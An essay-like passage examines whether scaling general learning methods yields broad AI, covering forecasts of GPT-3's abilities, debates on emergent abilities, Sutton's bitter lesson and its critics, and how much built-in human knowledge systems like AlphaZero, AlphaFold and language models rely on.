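Gwern names Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ilya Sutskever, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei as people who expected deep learning to go this far, though they predicted rather different things.

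In 1998 the roboticist Moravec forecast that affordable computers would reach the power of a lizard's or mouse's brain in the 2010s and of a human brain in the 2020s. He argued that AI had stood still for thirty of its first fifty years for lack of hardware, and that the next fifty would go much faster. His forecast of when cheap computing would make AI advance rapidly was impressive, but it did not specify what kind of program would use the computing or whether one program would do many things.

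In 2009, Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, forecast human-level AI for around 2028, based partly on the exponential growth of compute. As of 2026, that date has not yet arrived. The forecast covered when human-level AI would arrive, but not what kinds of systems would come before it. A series of improving narrow systems, followed by a breakthrough in 2027, would have fitted the forecast as well as GPT-3 did.

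Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of GPT-2's designers, said in the summer of 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." No experiment could contradict that, because it doesn't specify how much compute or which things. Amodei, who also worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, has since described a document from around 2017 that he called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He says its claim was that compute, data and a suitable objective matter far more than clever techniques. The document was internal, so outsiders could not check it beforehand. The best evidence of what these two believed is that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on training GPT-3.

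OpenAI's published papers came closest to a forecast of multitask models. In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found that one of its internal units tracked whether a review was positive. In June 2018 the paper on the first GPT, "Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training", reported that the model's scores on several tasks it had not been trained for rose steadily during pretraining. The paper suggested that the model learns such tasks because they help it predict text. This was also the central idea of GPT-2 and, two years after the first GPT, of GPT-3.

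A few researchers at OpenAI predicted the direction of progress and staked money on it. But the only figures they published in advance were the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, which concerned a model's loss.

Even Gwern, an enthusiast for the scaling hypothesis, answered "Not that I know of" when he asked himself whether anyone had predicted GPT-3's results quantitatively. In December 2020 he added that no one was on record as predicting the specific abilities of GPT-2 or GPT-3. He also complained that almost no researcher was willing to say what a model of 1, 10 or 100 trillion parameters could do.

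He also asked the skeptics whether they had predicted anything like GPT-3 in writing. They had not, and their position was more open to refutation. Ng had said in 2015 that human-level AI needed significantly different algorithms. GPT-3 did not refute this, since it was nowhere near human level. But anyone who held that existing methods could not produce a broad system at any scale was wrong by May 2020, unless GPT-3's breadth was the wrong kind.

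### Forecasts made after GPT-3

Once the trend was public, people began making forecasts that others could check. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* contains Gwern's expectations for the two years from May 2022, with marks he added later.

He expected methods that let a model reason in writing to keep improving, and noted in 2025 that they were still improving. He also expected neural networks to take over the analysis of data in tables, and marked that prediction as largely true. He predicted a surprise without specifying it, and suggested theorem proving as one area that might be close to a sudden advance. Language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, so the suggestion was good, but the two-year window was slightly too short.

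The error he considers most important was thinking that the big firms would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out six months later and started a race to do so. He had also expected the largest image models to stop being fooled by deliberately altered pictures. He marked this as unproven, because researchers had mostly moved on to other problems. He marked as unknown whether a larger Gato would generalise remarkably well.

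He left at least one doubtful forecast ungraded. He predicted no major progress in self-driving cars, but in August 2023 California allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. Overall, his record on the direction of research is good, but it is hard to score more exactly because he gave few numbers and no probabilities, and he graded the forecasts himself.

Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, ran a stricter test. In 2021 he had experienced forecasters compete for prizes by predicting the best scores AI systems would reach on several tests by June 2022. The tests included MATH, a set of difficult high-school competition problems, and MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects. His "AI Forecasting: One Year In" (2022) compares the forecasts with the results.

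| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9 percent when the contest began. The forecasters' median for 2025 was 52 percent, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly optimistic, but models nearly reached it three years early. On a test of resistance to altered images, however, progress was somewhat slower than the forecasters expected.

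Scale alone does not explain the result on MATH. The winning score came from Minerva, which Google built by training PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter language model, further on scientific and mathematical text. PaLM itself, three times the size of GPT-3, scored only 8.8 percent. Minerva scored 33.6 percent with one attempt per problem, and 50.3 percent when it made many attempts and the most common answer counted. If models had only grown larger, the forecasts would have been too optimistic. The forecasters missed the gain from suitable data, written reasoning and extra compute at answer time.

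MMLU, where Chinchilla had the best score, is more relevant to the question of breadth. The forecasters knew the test, the current best score and the published scaling laws, but after one year their forecast was still ten points too low.

### Did the abilities appear suddenly?

One explanation for such errors is that abilities arrive in jumps. Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues argued this in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Their examples included three-digit addition and MMLU, where models below roughly 10 billion parameters did little better than guessing and models of 70 billion or more did much better.

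If this is right, it weakens both sides of the dispute about narrowness, because today's failures do not show that a larger model will fail, and enthusiasts cannot say when it will succeed.

The arithmetic of multi-step tasks explains how smooth progress can look like a jump. Suppose an answer needs L tokens, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a completely correct answer is

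A = pᴸ.

A commenter called janus worked through an example in reply to nostalgebraist's *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). If a task takes 100 tokens and the model has a 0.9 probability of getting each one right, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 0.99 it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 0.999 about 90 percent. Gradual improvement at each step therefore looks to the user like a useless system becoming a dependable one.

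Nostalgebraist pointed out a limit to this explanation. Writing ordinary prose also takes many steps, yet its quality improves smoothly as models grow. This is partly because an odd word does not ruin a paragraph the way a wrong digit ruins a sum, and partly because even small models choose acceptable words nearly every time. The formula produces a visible jump only when p passes through a particular range, which depends on the task.

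Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo turned the idea into a general objection in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023). They measured how far arithmetic answers from models in the GPT-3 family were from the right ones, instead of marking them right or wrong. Scored this way, the models improved smoothly with size instead of suddenly. Using more test problems also showed that the smaller models did slightly better than chance. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, they found that over 92 percent of the claimed jumps occurred under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the right option highest.

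This is convincing as an account of the models' inner progress. Wei, Tay and colleagues had themselves noted that the loss on some tasks falls steadily while accuracy stays near zero. The gaps between model sizes also exaggerate the effect. OpenAI trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so GPT-3's jump to a perfect score at two-digit addition looks more abrupt than it would with a few models in between.

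But partial credit does not always measure what matters. Someone who relies on a program to add up invoices cares whether the total is right, and someone worried about a model breaking into a computer network cares whether it can complete the break-in. For those purposes, the jump is real even if its cause is gradual. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo give a reason to think that forecasters could predict some jumps by measuring p in small models, extending its trend and then calculating A from the result.

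### How well task scores can be predicted now

Developers have since done this with some success. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) describes a forecast of how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The forecast used the formula

−mean[log(pass rate)] = α C^(−k),

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. OpenAI registered the forecasts before training finished. It sorted most of the problems into six groups by difficulty, and the forecasts were fairly accurate for all but the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. The report also mentions a task on which larger models had been getting steadily worse, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

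In 2024, Meta predicted its largest Llama 3 model's score on a science exam in two steps. Its researchers first predicted the loss on the correct answers from the amount of compute, and then predicted accuracy from that loss. The method extended the trend across four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the model's actual score.

These are good results on selected tests. In "Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks" (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho looked at a wider range of published results and found that task performance followed a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because a model can give the right option a steadily higher probability and still choose wrongly, if the probability of a wrong option has risen even more. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probability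 of every option.

The prompt can matter as much as the model. When Janus asked GPT-3 to sort lists of five whole numbers, the model got 28 percent right with a plain English description of the task, 50 percent with ten examples, and 76 percent with a prompt that looked like documentation for the programming language Python. So a forecast of GPT-3's sorting score could have been wrong by almost 50 percentage points even if the forecaster had estimated everything about the model itself perfectly.

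All these methods also need an existing test. In 2018, researchers could forecast translation by extending the trend in translation systems' scores. They couldn't do the same for how well text predictors learn a new puzzle from their prompt, because nobody had a series of scores for that.

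## What counts as built-in knowledge

Nobody wrote rules of grammar or arithmetic into GPT-3, but people had written nearly all the text it learned from. Critics of the bitter lesson often argue from facts like this that when a learning system replaces a hand-built one, human knowledge only moves somewhere else, such as into the choice of examples or the design of the network. If they are right, and every new task needs new human knowledge in some form, AI systems can become broader only as fast as people supply that knowledge, however cheap compute gets.

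### Where people put knowledge

Designers can build their knowledge into a system in at least seven ways. How much of this work they have to repeat for each new task matters most to the dispute about narrowness.

| Form | Example | Work for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Deep Blue's half bonus for a rook behind certain pawns | Experts write new rules |
| Features | Hand-written descriptions of edges in a photograph | Engineers design new measurements |
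| Network layout | Convolution, which applies one filter everywhere in an image | A new design, unless one layout suits many tasks |
| Labels | The category attached to each ImageNet photograph | People label new examples |
| Training text | Web pages and books | Often none, if the text already covers the task |
| Objectives | The score in an Atari game | A new measure of success, unless an existing one fits |
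| Engineering effort | Tuning the step size, filtering data, debugging | Some, though much carries over |

Sutton advised researchers to build in only the means of discovery. He was mainly arguing against building in rules, features and layout, and he wanted to leave out even symmetries. He said much less about labels, text and objectives.

Objectives can be hard to get right. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a reply to Sutton published the same month as his essay, describes an experiment in which Facebook researchers wanted bots to learn to negotiate in English. The researchers rewarded the bots for the deals they made, and the bots made good deals but drifted away from English. *The Wrong Classroom* makes the same point about chess, which early researchers chose as an objective because they thought a machine could win only if it had humanlike intelligence.

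No learning method can do without assumptions altogether. Inductive bias is the technical name for whatever makes a method prefer one general rule over another when both fit its examples. Marcus's experiment with even numbers gives an idea of how much of it a task can need. Take the numbers 0 to 15, written with four binary digits, and suppose a learner has seen all eight even numbers copied correctly. Each of the eight odd numbers could still have any of 16 answers, so

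16⁸ = 2³²

different tables of answers fit the examples perfectly. Only one of them copies every odd number. Picking it out takes 32 bits of information that the examples do not contain.

*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) defines the term in much this way, as the information needed to specify models that generalise well. It found that neural networks contain far more inductive bias than other flexible kinds of model. In the copying task, a designer could provide the missing 32 bits by making the network treat every digit alike. Data could also provide them, since each odd number added to the examples settles four of the 32.

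### Brooks's six objections

Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He called it "sleight of hand" to credit general methods while ignoring the human work that goes into data, network design and chips.

Brooks's first example was convolution, which builds in the knowledge that objects can appear anywhere in a photograph. He thought that making a network learn this from data would be pedantic and would increase the compute needed by many orders of magnitude.

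Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested this with the Vision Transformer, described in "An Image is Worth 16x16 Words" (2020). They cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and fed the squares to a transformer as if they were words. The network had no convolution filters sliding over the image, and at the start of training it had no information about which squares were neighbours, so it had to learn the layout of a picture from examples.

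Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, the Vision Transformer did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. On random subsets of Google's private collection of 303 million images, a convolutional network was well ahead with 9 million images, but a Vision Transformer of about the same speed overtook it by 90 million. The largest Vision Transformer, trained on the full collection, classified 88.6 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 87.5 percent for a leading convolutional network trained on the same collection. It also used about a quarter of the compute (2,500 processor-days against 9,900).

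Brooks was wrong about compute, but learning the structure of images did take much more data. *The bitter lesson six years on* says that, with enough scale, systems can learn what designers used to build in.

Two later results make the case less one-sided. Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook raised a mid-sized Vision Transformer's accuracy from 77.9 to 83.1 percent using only ImageNet, largely by cropping, distorting and blending the photographs during training. People chose those alterations because they know that a cropped photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so they had put some of the built-in knowledge back through the data. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and matched Vision Transformers that had used similar compute. At that scale, convolution was unnecessary but did no harm, which counts against Sutton's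 claim that built-in knowledge eventually holds systems back.

Brooks's next example was a network that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a speed limit sign. People would not make that mistake, he wrote, because they know that stop signs are red and can judge an object's colour under different lighting. He argued that collecting enough labelled pictures to teach a network this would be "just as much building knowledge in" as programming it directly.

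Labels written specifically for training turned out to be less necessary than he expected. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model called CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, paired with existing text. CLIP scored 76.2 percent on ImageNet without training on any of its labelled photographs, matching a well-known network that had trained on all of them. The knowledge still came from people, but nobody had to label a new collection for each set of categories. It is less clear whether tape on a sign can still cause such models to misclassify it, as Gwern found when he graded his own forecast about altered images.

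Brooks also said that for most problems a person still had to design a specific network and training procedure. This was true in 2019 but is much less true now. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) describes a general shift towards using similar transformers for images, language and tables of data. People still put great effort into training procedures, as the Chinchilla episode showed, but an improvement to a transformer now helps with every task the model does, unlike a rule about rooks, which helps only in chess.

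His fourth objection was that people can learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from billions, and that only very large companies could afford the computing. Both points hold up fairly well. GPT-3 could learn a new word puzzle from a few examples in its prompt, but only after training on 300 billion tokens. The largest training runs are further beyond a university's budget than they were in 2019. But neither point contradicts Sutton, who argued that general methods win when compute is plentiful and never said they learn efficiently.

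Brooks then pointed out that chips were improving more slowly. He reported that some chip designers thought the doubling time for computation on a chip was going from one year to twenty. Nielsen guessed that specialised chips and circuits stacked in three dimensions might still increase computing power per dollar by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. He also guessed that companies would become willing to spend more on each network. Spending made the bigger difference at first. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grew more than 1,000-fold between GPT-3 and 2025, largely because companies bought many more chips.

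Power consumption is still a problem. Brooks pointed out that the computers in self-driving cars used 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives the company's goal as a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on the same 20 watts.

The last objection was that engineers were designing chips around particular networks, so each new machine learning problem would need new hardware. That has mostly not happened, because the problems came to use the same type of network. The same processors now run transformers for text, images and proteins.

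Brooks concluded that researchers should count everything that goes into a solution, including human ingenuity. This is sensible advice for choosing how to build a system. But it is a reason to expect narrow systems only if people have to supply most of it again for each task, and that has become less true of labels, network design and chips since 2019.

### What AlphaZero started with

Marcus had made a related argument a year before Sutton's essay, about programs that supposedly learned from nothing. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a way to check such claims:

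cognition = f(a, r, k, e).

Here a stands for the learning and reasoning procedures a system has from the start, r for its built-in ways of representing things, k for its built-in knowledge, and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be very small.

AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it the rules and symmetries of Go, the layout of the board, convolution and a tree search. For chess they left out the symmetries, because a rotated chess position is not equivalent to the original. Marcus noted that someone had to know chess to make that choice. DeepMind's earlier Atari player had less built in, with no rules and no search, and he inferred that the extra structure partly explained the later programs' success.

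He also thought that a single method for both board games and video games would probably need more built-in machinery than a method for either alone. DeepMind's MuZero, announced in November 2019, is a partial test of this. It used one method for Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games, and it learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of having the rules programmed in. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Its designers removed knowledge of the games but kept the tree search, and they still trained a separate network for each game.

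In 2024 another DeepMind team removed the search too. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to choose chess moves directly from the position. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. But its training still depended on search, because it learned from positions taken from 10 million games, with moves scored by Stockfish, the search-based program that AlphaZero had beaten.

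Marcus was right that AlphaZero had built-in knowledge, but that does not mean AGI needs a long list of built-in parts. In a 2017 debate, he proposed ten, including objects, causality and the difference between a kind of thing and an individual example of it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, answered that none of them had to be innate. Large language models have since learned to handle all ten in text to a considerable degree, without anyone building them in. Marcus conceded that his positive case for built-in knowledge was the weaker part of his argument, because nobody had searched systematically for the built-in knowledge that would help most across many problems.

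### When data can replace structure

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, gave a more general answer in "Do we still need models or just more data and compute?" (April 2019). He worked on networks with geometric symmetries built in. Welling thought Sutton had said too much about compute and too little about data. He argued that designers can rely on the data when they have enough of it, but have to fill the gaps with human knowledge when they don't.

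Statisticians explain this trade-off by splitting a method's average squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is error from wrong or oversimplified assumptions, and variance is error from chance features of a particular sample. Building an assumption into a model lowers variance but adds bias if the assumption is not quite true. More data also lowers variance, so the advantage of the built-in assumption shrinks while any bias it added remains. The Vision Transformer followed this pattern when it overtook the convolutional network at between 9 and 90 million training images.

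Welling distinguished interpolation from extrapolation. In Go, a program can generate unlimited games under the same rules it will play by later. A self-driving car keeps encountering situations that its training data do not cover, and he expected those situations to require models of how the world produces the data. This resembles Marcus's argument that networks cannot go beyond their examples, and both arguments overlook that whether a situation is new depends on how broad the data are.

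Designers do not always have to choose between flexibility and built-in preferences. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* reports good results with flexible models that have only a mild preference for simple or symmetric solutions. This preference guides the model when there is little data, but more data can override it.

### Proteins

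Protein structure prediction is a demanding test for general methods because people know a lot of relevant physics and the data are expensive. The task is to predict the shape a protein folds into from its chain of amino acids. In Nielsen's notes, DeepMind's Danilo Rezende cites protein folding as a field where progress came from combining machine learning with knowledge such as symmetries. He suggests that the bitter lesson applies more where such knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

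AlphaFold 2, which won the field's main contest by a wide margin in 2020, fits that description. DeepMind had about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over decades. For each protein, the program looked up related proteins in other species. If two places in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch. The network also updated its estimates for pairs of amino acids in triangles, because distances in space have to satisfy

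d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k).

Another part of the network ensured that rotating the whole protein would not change the predicted shape.

DeepMind removed some of this built-in knowledge in AlphaFold 3 (2024). The new system kept the triangles but relied less on related proteins, and it predicted the position of every atom directly. It had no built-in treatment of rotation, so DeepMind trained it on randomly rotated molecules instead. One reason for the change was that AlphaFold 2's built-in structure was made for chains of amino acids, while the simpler design let one network also handle DNA, RNA and drug molecules.

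Other groups went further. In 2023 Zeming Lin and colleagues at Meta published ESMFold, which replaced the search for related proteins with a language model trained on protein sequences. It scored 0.68 on the proteins from the 2020 contest, compared with 0.85 for AlphaFold 2, on a similarity measure where 1 is perfect. In 2025 Apple's SimpleFold dropped the triangles as well and used ordinary transformer layers. It came fairly close to AlphaFold 2 on one standard test but was further behind on the harder contest proteins.

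SimpleFold needed about 9 million training structures, roughly fifty times as many as laboratories had measured by 2020. Nearly all of them were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. AlphaFold 3 had also trained partly on AlphaFold 2's predictions. The plain models could do without built-in geometry partly because an earlier model that had it produced training data for them.

An OECD analysis of AI in science said it was "highly inefficient" to learn distances in proteins from patterns in data alone, and predicted that progress would require symbolic representation and an understanding of causes. The protein models support the claim about efficiency much better than they support the prediction. None of them uses explicit symbolic reasoning about causes, and the later ones contain less physics than AlphaFold 2.

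### Workflows for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and take many steps towards a goal. Developers of early agents often wrote the steps out by hand, creating a workflow that was a set of rules about how people work. A report-writing agent, for example, might have separate prompts for planning, searching, drafting and checking, with ordinary code to pass the results along.

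Ethan Mollick writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that newer models have made much of this unnecessary. He says they learned to plan their own steps and find the information they needed, which replaced elaborate chains of prompts and systems for feeding them documents. Mollick, who studies and teaches management, had predicted that getting many agents to cooperate would still take careful design, rather like building a company, but he now says he was wrong.

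Mollick changed his mind because of how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026. The company put thousands of agents into a few groups, redirected them once as they made progress, and had its Codex tool pass the best ideas between groups. The agents arranged the rest themselves and sent about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. Mollick saw something similar on a small scale. When he asked Codex for ideas for an article, it started three agents, and when he described three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen.

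This is good evidence that elaborate human management is no longer necessary. It is weaker evidence that such management wouldn't help, since nobody ran the same ten thousand agents with a better organisation for comparison. OpenAI also chose the problems and built the tools. But the case bears directly on breadth, because a model that plans its own work isn't limited to the one kind of job a hand-written workflow serves, and can take on jobs for which nobody has written a workflow.

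### Where structure still helped in 2026

Some hand-written guidance for agents does still pay. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, argue that human knowledge matters most where feedback is slow. If each attempt takes time τ to check, a team that can run k checks in parallel for a total time B gets

M = kB/τ

attempts. When a check takes an hour, a million checks one after another take 114 years. A thousand parallel checkers would cut that to about six weeks, so the limit is less absolute than it sounds, but nobody can easily run a thousand chemistry laboratories at once.

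Rozanov and colleagues tested this on writing fast programs for graphics processors, where checking a program takes minutes. The usual approach lets a model revise its program after seeing the results. They added advice for each stage at which a program can fail, in the order human experts fix problems: first make it compile, then run, then give correct results, then run fast. The table gives the share of 100 tasks for which the model wrote a correct program.

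| Model | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 2% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B (further trained on code) | 22% | 23% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21% | 33% |

The advice helped every general model in the experiment. But further training on code helped Qwen3 more than the advice did, and after that training the advice added almost nothing. This is another example of Welling's trade-off. The experiment shows that expert advice helps models that have seen too little of a task. It doesn't test the claim about slow feedback, because it did not vary how long feedback took. The models were also weaker than the ones Mollick was using, which may explain why hand-written steps still helped them.

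Network design is another example. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small language models to test whether one design suits all kinds of text. They changed only the activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to numbers between its main calculations. They used a first round of training to fit two of these curves to a particular data set, then froze the curves and trained new models from scratch with them.

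The tuned curves beat the standard ones on all seven data sets, which covered English, computer code and mathematics. Only 128 numbers passed from the first round to the second, so a very small change in design made a measurable difference. Curves tuned on ordinary English also worked well for code, but those tuned on mathematics did badly on English. Within mathematics, tuning raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points for a model trained on all 56 types of question, and by 3.5 to 7.5 points for models trained on a single type.

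A shared design therefore gives up some performance on each task, at least in models of 40 to 120 million parameters. Teney and colleagues do not know whether the gains would persist in large models. In the dispute with Sutton, their result supports the case for specialised structure, but a learning procedure found that structure, as Sutton recommended.

Whether to build in knowledge is still an open question in physics. Chemists use neural networks to predict the forces between atoms, and they can either build in symmetries and conservation laws or train a plainer network on more simulations. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) describes this choice as a central tension in the field, and notes that the symmetries are facts about the world, not rules of thumb. The distinction is fair because a true assumption adds no bias, though more data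 can make it redundant.

It is hard to tell in advance which structure will become redundant. *Bias is the Absence of Data* discusses WAFT, a model that works out how each point in a video moves from one frame to the next. Earlier models built a large table comparing every patch of one frame with patches of the next, which seemed the natural way to find matches. WAFT's designers no longer needed the table once they started from networks pretrained on many images, but they still needed the model to make a rough guess and refine it repeatedly. When they used the same compute for a single direct guess, the error nearly doubled.

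### Is human text built-in knowledge?

Language models are the hardest case because their success is the main evidence that general methods can produce broad systems, yet almost everything they learn in pretraining comes from text that people wrote.

In an ICLR Blogposts essay, Anna Rogers calls human text a loophole in the bitter lesson. Sutton's main examples were games, where a program can generate as much data as needed. Text exists only because people wrote it, and a model that generates more of it is still relying indirectly on their knowledge. She thinks scaling made AI depend more on handcrafted knowledge and left researchers with less control over it. Developers now choose training text by how much it improves scores on particular tests. To her, this resembles the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, except that hundreds of examples now replace each pattern.

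Sutton is undecided about how to classify language models. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he said that they use massive computation and are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects them to reach the limits of their data and be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience. If that happens, language models would be another example of human knowledge helping at first but later being outperformed. He also said, however, that the lesson was an observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy.

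Sutton's deeper objection is that predicting text gives a system no goal. In reinforcement learning, an action is right if it brings reward, so the system can check its beliefs against what happens. A language model learns what a person would say in a situation, which he argued is different from learning what will happen. He also doubted that a model can acquire all it needs before anyone uses it, because the world is too big and an assistant has to learn the habits of particular people while it works with them.

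Sutton estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital. Oak Lab is meant to build agents that keep learning from experience for as long as they run. In August 2026, the technology news site The Next Web reported that Sutton had also called the industry's growing use of synthetic data (text that models write to train other models) "a big mistake". The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his complaint that a purely generative model cannot distinguish a discovery from an error because it cannot evaluate its own results.

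The fullest statement of the alternative is "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (April 2025), by Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. They argue that the best human data will soon run out and that imitation cannot lead to knowledge nobody has yet. They write that a model that had learned to imitate human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and one from 300 years ago through Newton's mechanics. To get further, an agent has to act, make predictions and see them fail. They want rewards to come from measurements in the world, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, because human judges will mark down good ideas they don't understand.

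Silver and Sutton's leading example of learning from experience, AlphaProof, started from human data. AlphaProof is a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a language a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

Patel argued something similar in the interview. He agreed that most future compute would go into learning from experience, but asked why a language model could not be the starting point. He argued that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right, and experience can then improve on those. Sutton replied that one could always start with human knowledge in principle, but that in practice researchers got locked into it and lost to people with more scalable methods.

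In a follow-up essay that October, Patel compared human text to fossil fuel, which cannot last but may have been necessary to reach whatever comes next. He also pointed out that the AlphaGo that learned from human games was already better than any person, though the version that learned without them was better still.

The narrowness argument depends more on whether people have to supply knowledge again for each task than on whether text counts as knowledge. Text is human knowledge, so Rogers and Brooks are right that compute did not replace people. But the people who wrote the web were not trying to build a translator or a calculator, and one collection of their writing served for both, whereas people had to supply rules, features and labels separately for each task.

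### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known test of how far a language model can go beyond imitation. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to copy after pretraining, yet the model learned to correct its own earlier steps. But R1-Zero is a limited test of learning without human knowledge, because its base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text and code.

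A rough calculation shows how much that start was worth. The model picks each token from a vocabulary of about 129,000. If a correct answer takes five tokens, a network that chose them at random would produce it about once in

129,000⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²⁵

attempts, and without a correct answer there is no reward to learn from. The pretrained model already solved about one in six of the problems from the AIME mathematics contest before any reinforcement learning. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because one side wins a fair share of games even when both play terribly. A mathematics problem gives no such credit for playing badly against an equal.

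Several studies in 2025 tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more of the problems at least once when given up to hundreds of attempts. Training had apparently made good reasoning more frequent without extending it to new problems. Rulin Shao and colleagues found that rewarding one Qwen model at random raised its score on a mathematics test by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the ability must have come from pretraining. Random rewards generally failed to help other families of models.

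However, Nvidia researchers who trained a small model with reinforcement learning for much longer reported that it learned to solve some puzzles the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. So reinforcement learning can add abilities, though in the shorter runs it mostly brought out existing ones. Work such as the Navier–Stokes proof also shows that AI systems that start from human text can go beyond what people already know. Sutton might answer, as he did when Patel brought up the Mathematical Olympiad, that mathematics is a special case because the consequences of an assumption can be computed, while those of an action in the world have to be learned.

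DeepSeek's results are also evidence against rejecting all synthetic data. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 47 percent of the contest problems when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly. The same model solved 72.6 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by the larger R1. Copying another model's text worked far better for the smaller model than learning from its own experience. But DeepSeek had filtered the reasoning by checking answers where it could, so the text reflected what R1 had learned from experience as well as what it had learned by imitating people.

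AI training again depends on human work, now in choosing what to reward. Rogers cites Ilya Sutskever's view that reinforcement learning on language models currently takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining did. Someone has to collect the problems and write the programs that check the answers, and a program that checks algebra can't check contract law. This form of Brooks's objection holds up best, because the work must be repeated for each subject. In "Absolute Zero" (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid part of this work by having a pretrained model invent its own programming problems and learn from running the code. The model improved at mathematics as well as programming, although it practised only on coding problems.

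## The reply that broad training is not general intelligence

After GPT-3, skeptics could no longer say that every successful AI system did only one job. Many still believed that general AI needs new ideas, but they gave a different reason. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the society whose fellows Etzioni had surveyed nine years earlier, published a report on the future of AI research. It included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76 percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

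The question did not mention a date, so the answers are weak evidence about whether AGI is far off. It also did not distinguish larger pretraining runs from reinforcement learning or from compute used at answer time. Someone who thought scale was necessary but one more idea was missing could also have answered "unlikely". The survey came before nearly all the results described below.

The doubts rest on several arguments. Sutton argued that text predictors have no goals. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that AI systems learn inefficiently, and Marcus argued that they fail on anything unlike their training data. Yann LeCun and three colleagues argued that nobody should aim for generality.

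### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that we can't judge a machine's intelligence by its skill at a task the way we judge a person's. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can safely assume that a person who plays it well is intelligent. But developers can make a machine skilled by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, and neither has to make it any better at learning something else.

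Chollet's extreme example is a table that stores the right action for an enormous number of situations in a video game. In a new situation, the program copies the action from the most similar stored one. With enough data it would play superbly, although it can barely generalise. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were not very different. OpenAI's Dota 2 program, which could only play with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, beat top players after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Within days of its public release, weaker players found strategies that reliably beat it.

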